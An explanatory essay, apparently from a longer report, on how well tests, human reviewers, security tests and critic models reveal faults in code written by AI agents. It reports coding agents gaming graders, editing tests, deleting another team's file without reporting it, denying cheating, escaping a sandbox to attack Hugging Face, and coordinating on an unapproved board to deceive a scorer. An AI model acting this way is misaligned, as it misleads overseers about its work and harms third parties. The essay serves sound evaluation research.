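The models in those two benchmarks are mostly a year or more old. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a reward-hacking benchmark that covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also lists rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, between 8.0% and 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

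These scenarios cover more than test gaming. Faisal counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report this. That is a serious fault, but it isn't a way of passing a software test, so the 62.8% is not the share of Gemini 3.8 Flash's programs that pass their tests dishonestly.

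The scenarios run in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, so the rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The data can't reliably rank the best models, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

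A low rate of gaming on one set of scenarios may not carry over to another. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Gabor and colleagues saw gaming decline across Anthropic's successive reasoning models, but they couldn't rule out that it had only moved to harder tasks. If agents game tests mainly when they are stuck, a fixed benchmark will show less gaming as they improve, even if they still game tests just as often on problems they can't solve.

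### Hiding the tests and protecting the grader

The most direct remedy is to hide some tests from the agent. In ImpossibleBench, hiding all of them reduced successful gaming to nearly zero, but it also lowered the agents' scores on the original, possible tasks. Tests often contain details that the specification leaves out, such as the name of a function, and an agent that can't see the tests has to guess those details. Hiding only some of the tests avoids much of this loss.

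Which faults show up depends on which tests are held back. A random selection from the existing tests will expose stored answers, but it will miss any fault that the full suite misses, which is how Claude Code's partial methods passed in EvilGenie. Tests that combine features will expose parts that don't work together. Neither helps with behaviour that nobody thought to test, such as what a compiler does with invalid programs.

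A held-out test also has to stay hidden. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent finds information it would not have in the real setting, and cites examples from SWE-bench Verified. For instance, an agent with internet access may find the published fix. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in developers' training data.

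The grader also needs protection, because a result means little if the agent can change the tests or the program that runs them. Zhong and colleagues gave agents read-only access to the tests and restored the originals before grading. Agents could still benefit from seeing the tests, and the change worked well against models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that cheated mainly by editing them. But it did not stop agents from writing code that treats the tests' inputs specially, because that code is in the program rather than the tests.

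Isolation can also fail. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment of a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. About 1,200 of the agents exchanged messages on an unapproved board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

A second language model can look for gaming that tests miss, but its accuracy varies by task. In EvilGenie, GPT-5 made one false accusation on the sound problems and missed no known case, although the study had only 12 confirmed cases in all. In ImpossibleBench, model judges caught 86% to 89% of the gaming on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, where the code is longer. One judge accepted an agent's explanation that it had kept a wrong behaviour for "backward compatibility".

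### Why held-out tests wear out

A held-out suite loses its value if the agent keeps receiving its results. Suppose the agent submits a program, learns that held-out test 17 failed, fixes that case and submits again. After enough rounds it has worked through the whole suite, just as it could have with visible tests. The same happens if a person reads the failures and passes on hints. Feedback also gives an agent more chances to try gaming the tests after honest attempts have failed. Across the models in ImpossibleBench, allowing multiple submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the gaming rate on tasks whose tests conflict with the specification from 33% to 38%.

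Choosing between versions of a program by their total score on held-out tests can make that score misleadingly high, even if the agent never sees any test results. Suppose an agent writes 20 versions, each with a 70% chance of passing any given test, and the harness keeps the one that scores best on 100 held-out tests. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. If the versions fail independently, the best of 20 will on average score about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, or about 79%. On 100 new tests, it would average 70%, like the others. The effect is smaller in practice because real versions of one program share many of their faults.

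The remedy is to use a held-out suite for only a few decisions and then replace it. Developers can add the retired tests to the visible suite, where they can still catch old bugs that return. But someone has to write the new tests and work out the right answers, and the new tests may be harder or easier than the old ones, so scores are hard to compare over time. If a trusted implementation exists, a generator can produce unlimited new inputs, and the agent can't store the answers in advance. Most new software has no such implementation, so the number of new tests depends on how much time people will spend writing them.

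## What human reviewers and security tests find in code that passes

Human reviewers and security testers find many problems in code that passes its tests. A reviewer who knows the project may notice when reading a patch that it misses the point of the issue, breaks a feature that has no tests, or will be hard to maintain. Security testers look for harmful input that an honest user would never supply.

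### METR's study of maintainers' decisions

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four active project maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Two of the maintainers work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR didn't tell them which patches came from models, though they may have guessed some from the style.

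Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the automatic grader. METR used the other 31, which had failed it and covered 27 issues, to look for correct patches that the grader had rejected. It found correct patches for only one issue. In the main analysis, METR therefore counted every patch that failed the grader as one the maintainers would reject. The 31 patches were not a random sample, so this result is weak evidence that the grader rarely rejects correct patches.

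Reviewers are not perfectly consistent either. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 patches by human developers, all of which the projects had once merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to mergeable, so most of their objections must have been fairly small. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model scores 50% if the maintainers accepted its patches on 34% of tasks.

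On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the scaling, the gap was 34.9 points. The five models passed the automatic grader on about 56% of the tasks, so the maintainers accepted patches for about 21% of the tasks, a little over a third of those that passed. Dividing by 68% raises that share to about 55%. METR's main finding is therefore that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

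The scaling assumes that maintainers are needlessly strict with human and AI patches equally often. They may have recognised some of the human patches as changes already in their project, which would raise the 68% and make the models look worse than they are. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if it passed the grader and the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still only about half their automatic scores.

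The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so some of the variation between projects may come from differences between reviewers.

### Style, breakage and failure at the core task

The maintainers also gave a main reason for each rejection:

- **Code quality:** the patch is verbose or ignores the project's conventions.
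- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages something else in the project.
- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't resolve the issue, or it has bugs.

A few rejections had no recorded reason. Only the rejections for breakage and core failures concern correctness, so METR's result does not mean that half of passing patches are wrong. Those rejections also do not give an exact count of wrong patches, because the maintainers worked without their projects' usual automatic checks and may have missed bugs, including some in patches they rejected for style.

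The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed at the core task. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed them and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models', so models with similar test scores can leave a maintainer with quite different amounts of work.

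METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. Better instructions might remove many of the complaints about style. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than a real one. The study covers one benchmark and one harness, and its newest model dates from late 2025. The maintainers' scores seemed to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, but among models that were the best of their time the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, so it's unclear from these data whether the gap is growing.

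### Maintainers' standards and newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's study with 2026 models. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest successor, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks and set in advance the conditions a solution must meet to be merged. A patch that violates any condition marked as a "blocker" scores zero. Tests, commands and language-model judges check whether other patches meet the remaining conditions, and each patch gets a weighted score.

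In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on the same subset in version 1.1, according to LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that this version gives zero to runs that looked up a solution online, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the rise suggests that newer models meet maintainers' standards much more often. The new score can't be used to update METR's "roughly half", which is a share of passing patches, because FrontierCode combines correctness and quality in one score.

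One FrontierCode task shows why a maintainer might reject a program that behaves correctly. The agent has to send every warning in a C++ project through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the standard error stream. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the program's current output would detect the split. The maintainer made the split a blocker. If someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, the first line of each of these warnings will go to one place and the rest to another.

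Other review comments can become tests. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pydantic, a Python library that checks and converts data. A contributor added a way to leave certain extra fields out of the output. The feature worked, but it changed a public format that other people's code relied on, so a reviewer asked for a new optional parameter instead. One test can check that the fields are gone, and another that code written for the old format still works.

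He, Wang and colleagues built 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects around requirements like this. They gave four models both the bug description and the extra requirement, then tested separately whether each repair fixed the bug and met the requirement. Of the 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 (34%) violated the requirement. However, a language model had planted the bugs and adapted each requirement from a review in another project. The 34% therefore shows how often agents violated requirements they had been given in these tasks, and doesn't measure how often patches do so in ordinary work.

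### Why functional tests rarely ask about hostile input

A program can do everything its users ask and still have a vulnerability, which is a fault that lets an attacker make the program do something its owner would not allow. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that imports documents from an archive. The program unpacks ordinary archives correctly, but a specially made one can cause it to write files outside the folder where they belong.

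A functional test of this program would supply an ordinary archive and check that the right files appear. To find the vulnerability, a tester would have to create an archive that no honest user would, then look for files in places the specification doesn't mention. Functional requirements usually describe what should happen for a given input, but many security requirements are that something must never happen, whatever the input, and a few test cases are poor evidence for that.

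An agent's own tests can have the same limitation. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a Java service that imports archives. The specification said to parse each entry as YAML, a common text format for structured data. Kimi K3 tested its service with 27 checks of its own, fixed a bug they revealed in the handling of corrupt archives, and expanded the set to 33 checks. The service then passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. It used a YAML parser in its default configuration, which let an attacker choose which Java classes to create by naming them in tags in the uploaded file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted parser and passed both sets of tests.

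A program can give the right answer and still leak information through how long it takes. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's version of Django's function for checking passwords. If an account exists but has no usable password, the function correctly refuses the login, but it does so immediately. For a username that doesn't exist, Django deliberately spends time on a fake password check. An attacker can measure the difference and learn that the account exists. The secure version does the same fake check in both cases. Both versions pass a functional test that compares only the answers.

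### How many working programs are insecure

Several benchmarks run functional and security tests on the same program. *BaxBench* (2025) did this for 392 tasks in which models wrote the server side of an application, and even the best of the 11 models rarely produced code that was both correct and secure. In *SecureVibeBench* (2025), the best agent produced correct and secure code on 23.8% of 105 C and C++ tasks.

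Zhao, Wang and colleagues built their benchmark, SusVibes, from repairs that developers had made to real vulnerabilities. For each of 186 tasks, they took the code from before the repair and removed the vulnerable feature. A language model then wrote a request for that feature without mentioning the risk. An agent had to implement it, and the researchers checked the result with the project's functional tests and a set of security tests. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent SWE-agent wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but 79.3% of those solutions were vulnerable, so only 11.8% of the tasks ended with code that was both working and secure.

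The Last Secure Code Benchmark, from October 2026, uses newer models and larger tasks. It has 150 vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Each vulnerability is the basis for three tasks, in which an agent has to write the affected functions, the affected files or a larger part of the project, so there are 450 tasks in total. The security tests attack the running program. Before accepting a task, Wu and colleagues confirmed that its security tests failed a copy of the vulnerable code with the repair pasted in as comments. This check excluded tests that searched the code for certain words instead of observing what it did.

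Six models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1% of the tasks, the highest share, and the other five did so on 16.4% to 24.7%. Wu and colleagues also reran four of the models with one added sentence in the instructions, which asked for secure code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The last two columns of the table are derived from their results.

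| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working programs | Same share, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% | 47% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 75% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 76% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 76% | 73% |

For three of the four models, a one-sentence security reminder made the code much more secure with almost no loss of function. This suggests that the models could avoid many of the vulnerabilities but didn't do so unprompted. Reminders helped less in SusVibes, where the agents that produced the 79.3% already had a general security reminder. Telling SWE-agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and the overall share that worked fell slightly.

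These rates don't apply to software in general, because every task comes from a place where a programmer had already made a security mistake. Wu and colleagues also favoured cases with long repairs in large projects. The results show that on such tasks, passing the functional tests is very weak evidence that the agent avoided the mistake. They don't show that agents write less secure code than people do. The original human code would score zero on both benchmarks, because a task qualifies only if that code passes the functional tests and fails the security tests.

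The results also varied by type of vulnerability. Across the six models, 34.3% of attempts at tasks about memory safety, such as not reading past the end of a list, were both working and secure. The figure was 0.7% for tasks about withholding private information and 2.4% for tasks in which an attacker could make the server send requests to addresses of the attacker's choice. A careful programmer checks the length of a list without being told, but the owner decides which data to withhold and which addresses to refuse, and those decisions were deliberately left out of the specifications. Some of these failures therefore resemble failures on the underspecified tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, where the agent has to guess what a hidden test requires. The reminder hardly helped with either type.

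The security tests can also be too lenient. They try particular attacks, so a program that resists those may still have other vulnerabilities. Success at one size of a task often didn't carry over to the other two. The best model wrote code that was both functional and secure at all three sizes for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities.

### What reverted changes miss

If so much passing code has problems, we might expect companies that use agents heavily to undo many changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged changes per engineer within a year. Over the study period, the share of changes that the company labelled as written by AI rose from almost zero to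 about 90%.

The average number of changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute only part of this rise to AI, and their main estimate of its effect is an increase of about 46%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of all changes than before. Developers also did not seem to spend more of their time fixing code they had just merged. They were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks.

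He, Agarwal and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of repairing it. Nobody would revert the Django password function for being slightly too fast unless they knew about the attack. Code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for years.

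Reverts can also fall as a share of changes while rising in number. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes a month and 20 of them (2%) are reverts. If it later makes 1,800 changes and 28 are reverts, the share falls to 1.6% even though the number of reverts has risen by 40%. These proportions match the study's estimates that changes per developer grew by a factor of 1.8 and reverts by a factor of 1.4. Bug fixes grew by a factor of 2.6, more than changes overall. They may have repaired old faults or new ones, and the researchers had no records showing which.

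The share of the company's changes that any person reviewed also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. A fault that a reviewer would once have caught is now more likely to be merged, and if it causes no visible failure, it won't show up in either the reviews or the reverts.

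Human approval can also be weak evidence. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 changes in which coding agents tried to make software faster. Maintainers quickly accepted or rejected them, mostly without giving a reason. When the researchers ran some of the rejected changes, most of the claimed improvements did not appear. The maintainers may have been right to reject those changes, but a reviewer who accepts a claimed speed-up without measuring it doesn't know whether it is real.

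### Whether tests save people any work

At the company He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, each reviewer had to handle about twice as many changes as before. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that tests don't always reduce this load. Developers rarely write tests before they ask an agent for code, so the agent usually writes both. Its tests are then not independent evidence, and someone has to read them to check whether they express what the user wanted. Wang, Yang and colleagues call this "a lateral shift" in mental effort rather than a reduction. They add that tests suit some users and tasks badly, because a person who can't program can't judge a test, and it is hard to define a pass for the design of a web page.

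They accept the main reply, that a good test encodes a requirement once and can then check it after every later change. If reading a test and confirming that it is right takes ten minutes, and trying the same feature by hand takes two, the test saves time from the sixth check onwards. A product that agents change several times a day may reach that point within a week, but a script that someone runs once and deletes never will.

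Reusing tests matters most for requirements that people would forget to check again. The Pydantic reviewer noticed the incompatible format once, but the next reviewer might not, whereas a test would catch it every time. Few people would build a malicious archive by hand after each edit to an importer, but a test can try one in a fraction of a second.

This works only if the test is correct and the requirement stays the same. A test that depends on a function's name or internal structure needs rechecking whenever someone reorganises the code. METR's maintainers rejected many patches for reasons that the existing tests didn't cover, so they would still have needed to review the patches if those tests had been reused.

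Wang, Yang and colleagues would like agents to give people evidence that is easier to interpret, such as visual previews and interactive summaries. A preview of the running program shows something about its behaviour, even to a user who can't read code. But a summary written by the agent is no more independent than a test written by it, and a person has to look at previews and summaries again after each change. Looking at the result is probably the easiest adequate check for a one-off chart, but spending ten minutes on a test is easier to justify for software that will change hundreds of times.

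## Experiments on agents that test and review their own work

A test that an agent writes for its own code is useful only if the agent can get the test right when it got the code wrong. Suppose a shop offers free shipping on orders over $50, and an agent reads this as "$50 or more". It might write this function and these tests:

```python
def free_shipping(total):
    return total >= 50

assert free_shipping(50)
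assert not free_shipping(49.99)
```

Both tests pass, and they check the boundary, where mistakes are common. But the customer should pay for shipping on an order of exactly $50. The first test contains the same error as the function, so it will fail if someone later corrects the function, making the correction look like a bug.

An agent can repeat an error from its code in its tests because it misread the specification and wrote both from that misreading, or because it took the expected result from its own code and assumed the code was right. A separate test author who never sees the code can't copy its results, but may still misread the specification in the same way.

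### Separate authors who make the same mistakes

The classic evidence is the 27-version experiment mentioned earlier, which Knight and Leveson (1986) report in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. At the time, some engineers proposed testing two versions of a critical program against each other and treating their output as correct whenever it matched.

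Students at two universities wrote the versions and were told not to discuss them with each other. The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then compared each version's results on the million inputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. Given how often each program failed, independent failures would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

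More than one student made the same mistake when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The points do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but these students handled only one of those cases. Knight and Leveson had already clarified the specification after problems in an earlier experiment, and they judged that none of the shared faults came from ambiguity in it. So even a clear specification doesn't prevent shared mistakes if part of the problem is hard. The experiment covered one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience.

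In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used AI to repeat an experiment on whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked for the same program from 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 versions passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more of these versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. They traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

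Using extra versions still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single version to 131 for a majority vote of three. A rough calculation from the expected figure of 115 suggests that the average for three would have been less than one if the versions had failed independently.

### Tests written before and after the code

An agent that tests its own work has usually just written the code, so its tests can repeat the code's mistakes. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They collected faulty solutions that five language models had written for short Python exercises. They then asked the models for tests, both in a conversation where the model had already written the faulty program and in a new one that contained only the task description. They counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty program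 and passed on a correct one.

Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, and tests written after the code detected about 14%. The difference was statistically significant for all five models. Coverage doesn't explain it, since both kinds of test ran at least 95% of the lines on average. The number of tests doesn't explain it either. With one technique, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many tests when it could see the code as when it had only the description, but those tests still detected fewer faults. Konstantinou and colleagues suspect that the tests written after the code more often expected the wrong results, though they didn't measure this directly.

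Even the better method missed three-quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to detect. Its 25% detection rate therefore doesn't apply to ordinary mistakes. Some of the missed faults may also be misreadings that the model repeated when it wrote the tests. Comparing these tests with tests from a different model would help show how many. The models were fairly small, and the exercises were much shorter than real projects.

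If one agent writes the tests first, the designers of the harness must decide whether the agent that writes the code may change them. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent writes a test and another repairs the code but cannot change the test. This prevents the second agent from changing a correct test to fit wrong code, but a wrong test may lead it to break correct code. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), a single agent writes the tests first and may later revise both the tests and the code. It can correct a bad test, but it can also change the test and the code until both contain the same error.

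An independently written test will still miss a bug if its writer never thinks of the input that triggers it. *VIBEPASS* (2026), a benchmark of 173 cases, tested how well 12 models could expose and repair hidden bugs. The models' own tests guided repairs at least as well as tests from other sources. The models struggled most with guessing what the fault might be.

### Telling agents to write more tests or fewer

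Agents differ greatly in how often they write tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined six models' attempts at the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 created a new test file on 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 created one on 83.6% and solved 74.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created one on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The count leaves out the project's existing tests and short checks typed on the command line, so GPT-5.2 may still have checked its work on the other tasks.

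Many of the new test files did little automatic checking. An assertion makes a test fail if a condition is false, but a print statement only displays a value, and the agent has to judge whether it is right. Chen and colleagues counted 8,796 assertions and 44,196 statements that printed a value in the files of the five models that wrote enough tests to compare. Printing values is a sensible way to find a bug, but an agent that has misread the issue may think a wrong value is right, and a print statement won't alert anyone if the value changes later.

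Chen and colleagues then reran four of the models with different instructions. The table's third column shows the share of tasks on which the model started or stopped writing test files as instructed.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks on which it complied | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 |
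| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 |

None of the changes in the number of solved tasks is statistically significant. The use of tokens (the units in which models process text) changed more, and Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens when told not to write tests.

The tests the agents wrote may still have helped. Both models that stopped writing them solved slightly fewer tasks, and for Kimi K2 Thinking the data are compatible with a drop of up to 6.4 percentage points. Each model attempted each task only once per instruction, so chance could have had a large effect on the results. GPT-5.2's total didn't change, but it solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. The projects in SWE-bench also already have many tests, which the agents could still run. An agent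 that starts a new program has no such tests, so an instruction to write none would probably do more damage.

### Comparing test files by people and agents

*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared 179,732 Python test files from changes that agents proposed to open-source projects with 24,941 from changes that people proposed. A program examined the text of each file without running it. It classified as strong 88.1% of the assertions in the people's files and 85.4% of those in a random sample of the agents' files. A strong assertion usually compares a result with a specific value. Agents tested more edge cases. For example, 27.7% of the agents' sampled files tested a zero, compared with 11.2% of the people's files. But the agents' files also contained more code that can make a test flaky, such as random numbers and access to files. They averaged 0.41 such patterns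 per file, compared with 0.30 in the people's files.

All three comparisons have problems. The program didn't recognise the plain `assert` statements that are standard in pytest, so it found assertions in only 7% of the people's files and 16% of the agents'. Jhanglani and colleagues acknowledge that this invalidates the direct comparison of assertion strength. The flakiness figures count risky patterns, not tests that gave different results when rerun.

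The edge-case figures also leave out any value that a test stores in a variable first. The program found no file in either group that tested a negative number, probably because of a bug. It searched for the single constant −1, which Python represents as a minus sign applied to 1. The comparison is reasonable evidence that agents often try zeros and empty inputs, but not that their tests check for the right results.

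### Seventeen ways to make an agent check its work

A harness can also make an agent check its own work or have something else check it. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* compares 17 ways of doing this with seven models. The researchers used about 30 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and planned three runs per task. Without any of these interventions, the models solved an average of 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks and 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks.

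In these ordinary runs on Terminal-Bench, agents rarely checked an edit before making the next. Depending on the model, a recognised checking command followed only 6.2% to 13.6% of the turns in which the agent edited a file. These percentages don't measure the share of work that agents checked, since an agent may reasonably make several edits before testing them together. But errors can accumulate between checks.

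The 17 designs fall into four layers, according to when the harness intervenes. Two designs instructed the agent at the start to run its work, inspect the output and fix any defects. Three reminded it to do so while it worked, for instance after an edit. Eight intervened when the agent tried to finish, or shortly before, by asking for another check or refusing to accept the work as complete. In the remaining four, a separate model called the critic reviewed the work and reported any defects to the agent to fix. The table gives the range of average gains in percentage points and the cost relative to a run without the intervention.

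| Layer | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–1.08 |
| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–1.12 |
| Checks on finishing | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.76 if the harness refused completion |
| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.25 |

Instructions and reminders required few resources, but their effects were small and uneven. The same initial instruction raised MiniMax-M2.5's score on SWE-bench by 12.6 points and lowered Qwen3.8-Max's by 2.3. Reminders led agents to run more checks, but the agents often checked the wrong thing. Kimi-K2.7-Code confirmed that a document compiled but overlooked word substitutions that the task didn't allow. DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that a database query returned the right data but not that it was fast enough.

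Extra checking sometimes did harm. After a reminder from the harness to recheck a deployment before finishing, Kimi-K2.7-Code published test content to the live branches and left it there. It therefore failed a task that it had passed without the reminder. When the harness refused to let agents finish, they took a median of 12 to 19 more steps, depending on the model. But the harness refused whether or not the work was wrong, so agents couldn't learn from a refusal what to fix.

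### What a separate critic added

The critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, started in a new conversation that contained the task and the agent's changes. In two of the four designs, the conversation also included the full record of what the agent had done. The critic could run commands in the agent's environment but had no permission to change the work.

In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a pattern that finds dates in log lines. It tested the pattern and declared the task finished. The critic then tried a line in which the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed the date. In another task, Qwen3.7-Max rewrote a COBOL program in Python, and its own checks passed. The critic then tried a calculation with a negative result. The Python program wrote a minus sign that the COBOL program would have left out, which broke the format of the record. In both cases, the agent used the failing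 example to fix its code, which then passed the official tests.

The gains are probably real, but their size is uncertain. Kimi-K2.7-Code gained 13.8 to 20.7 points on SWE-bench, far more than most of the other models. Without it, the average gains of the four critic designs on SWE-bench would be only 1.9 to 4.8 points. Nearly all the designs also share the same baseline runs, so if those runs scored low by chance, all of those designs would look better than they are. With about 90 runs per model on each benchmark, a difference of one or two points between designs could easily be due to chance.

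The benchmark tests used for scoring also contain errors, and a critic that finds a bug those tests miss gets no credit for it. A third set of 18 tasks avoided this problem by having people judge the results. The agents built games, interactive pages and other visual work, and raters compared versions from runs with and without an intervention. The raters worked for the company that helped run the study, but they didn't know which version was which. They preferred versions from the critic designs by a net 13 to 24 percentage points. Initial instructions and reminders did slightly worse than no intervention.

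The critic is a language model, so its judgment can vary even when the commands it runs are deterministic. The researchers took advantage of this variation by adding critics, which raised average accuracy on Terminal-Bench from 62.7% with one critic to 64.4% with two and 65.8% with four. The total cost, including repairs, was a third higher with four critics than with one. All the critics were the same model, so they probably missed some of the same faults.

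Bhati (2026) asks in *Beyond Code Generation* what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it. A failing example is independent evidence, because anyone can run it again and compare the result with the specification. The agent can also save it as a test, so that later checks of that case are deterministic. If the reviewing model finds nothing wrong, its approval is much weaker evidence, even if it ran several checks.

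### Reviewers that only give an opinion

Results for reviewers that only read the code are mixed. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), a reviewer saw a programming problem and a draft solution but couldn't run anything. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 71.6% of 116 problems without a review, 84.5% when it reviewed its own drafts, and 89.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed them, so most of the gain didn't require a different model. But no reviewer improved Claude Opus 4.7's drafts. *Adversarial Review* (2026) reports pass rates on similar problems of 77% with one reviewer and 75% with two, neither clearly different from the rate without a review.

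In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 series of 20 requests, in which each request built on the agent's code from the previous one. The agents' own tests barely reduced the chance that they submitted faulty work. Models asked to review a finished implementation and accept or reject it were right 53% of the time, little better than chance.

This is consistent with the critic's success, because a critic that reports specific failures doesn't need to be a good judge overall. The agent can try each reported example to see whether the fault is real, and even one real failure gives it something to fix. Cuadron and Gupta also found that agents repaired more of their faulty submissions when they learned which test had failed (between a quarter and a half) than when they learned only that their work had failed (between a tenth and a third).

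Undetected faults also affected later work. A request that started from faulty code failed about twice as often as one that started from sound code, and on average the agents completed only 51% of the series. When they received a message after each failed request and had one chance to repair it, they completed 59%. But the repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 points, the share of series in which an agent broke a previously passing test. The message was reliable because it came from hidden tests that the projects' developers had written for features they had already built. Someone who asks an agent for a new program usually has no such tests.

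## Reports from large programs built against a test suite

Some developers have such tests before an agent writes any code. A team moving a program to another language can reuse the old program's test suite, and anyone writing a C compiler can use the suites written for existing compilers. In 2026, several developers published accounts of agents that wrote very large programs under these conditions. Reading all that code closely would have taken far longer than writing it, so most of these projects largely replaced line-by-line review with tests or a reference program.

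### A C compiler written by 16 agents

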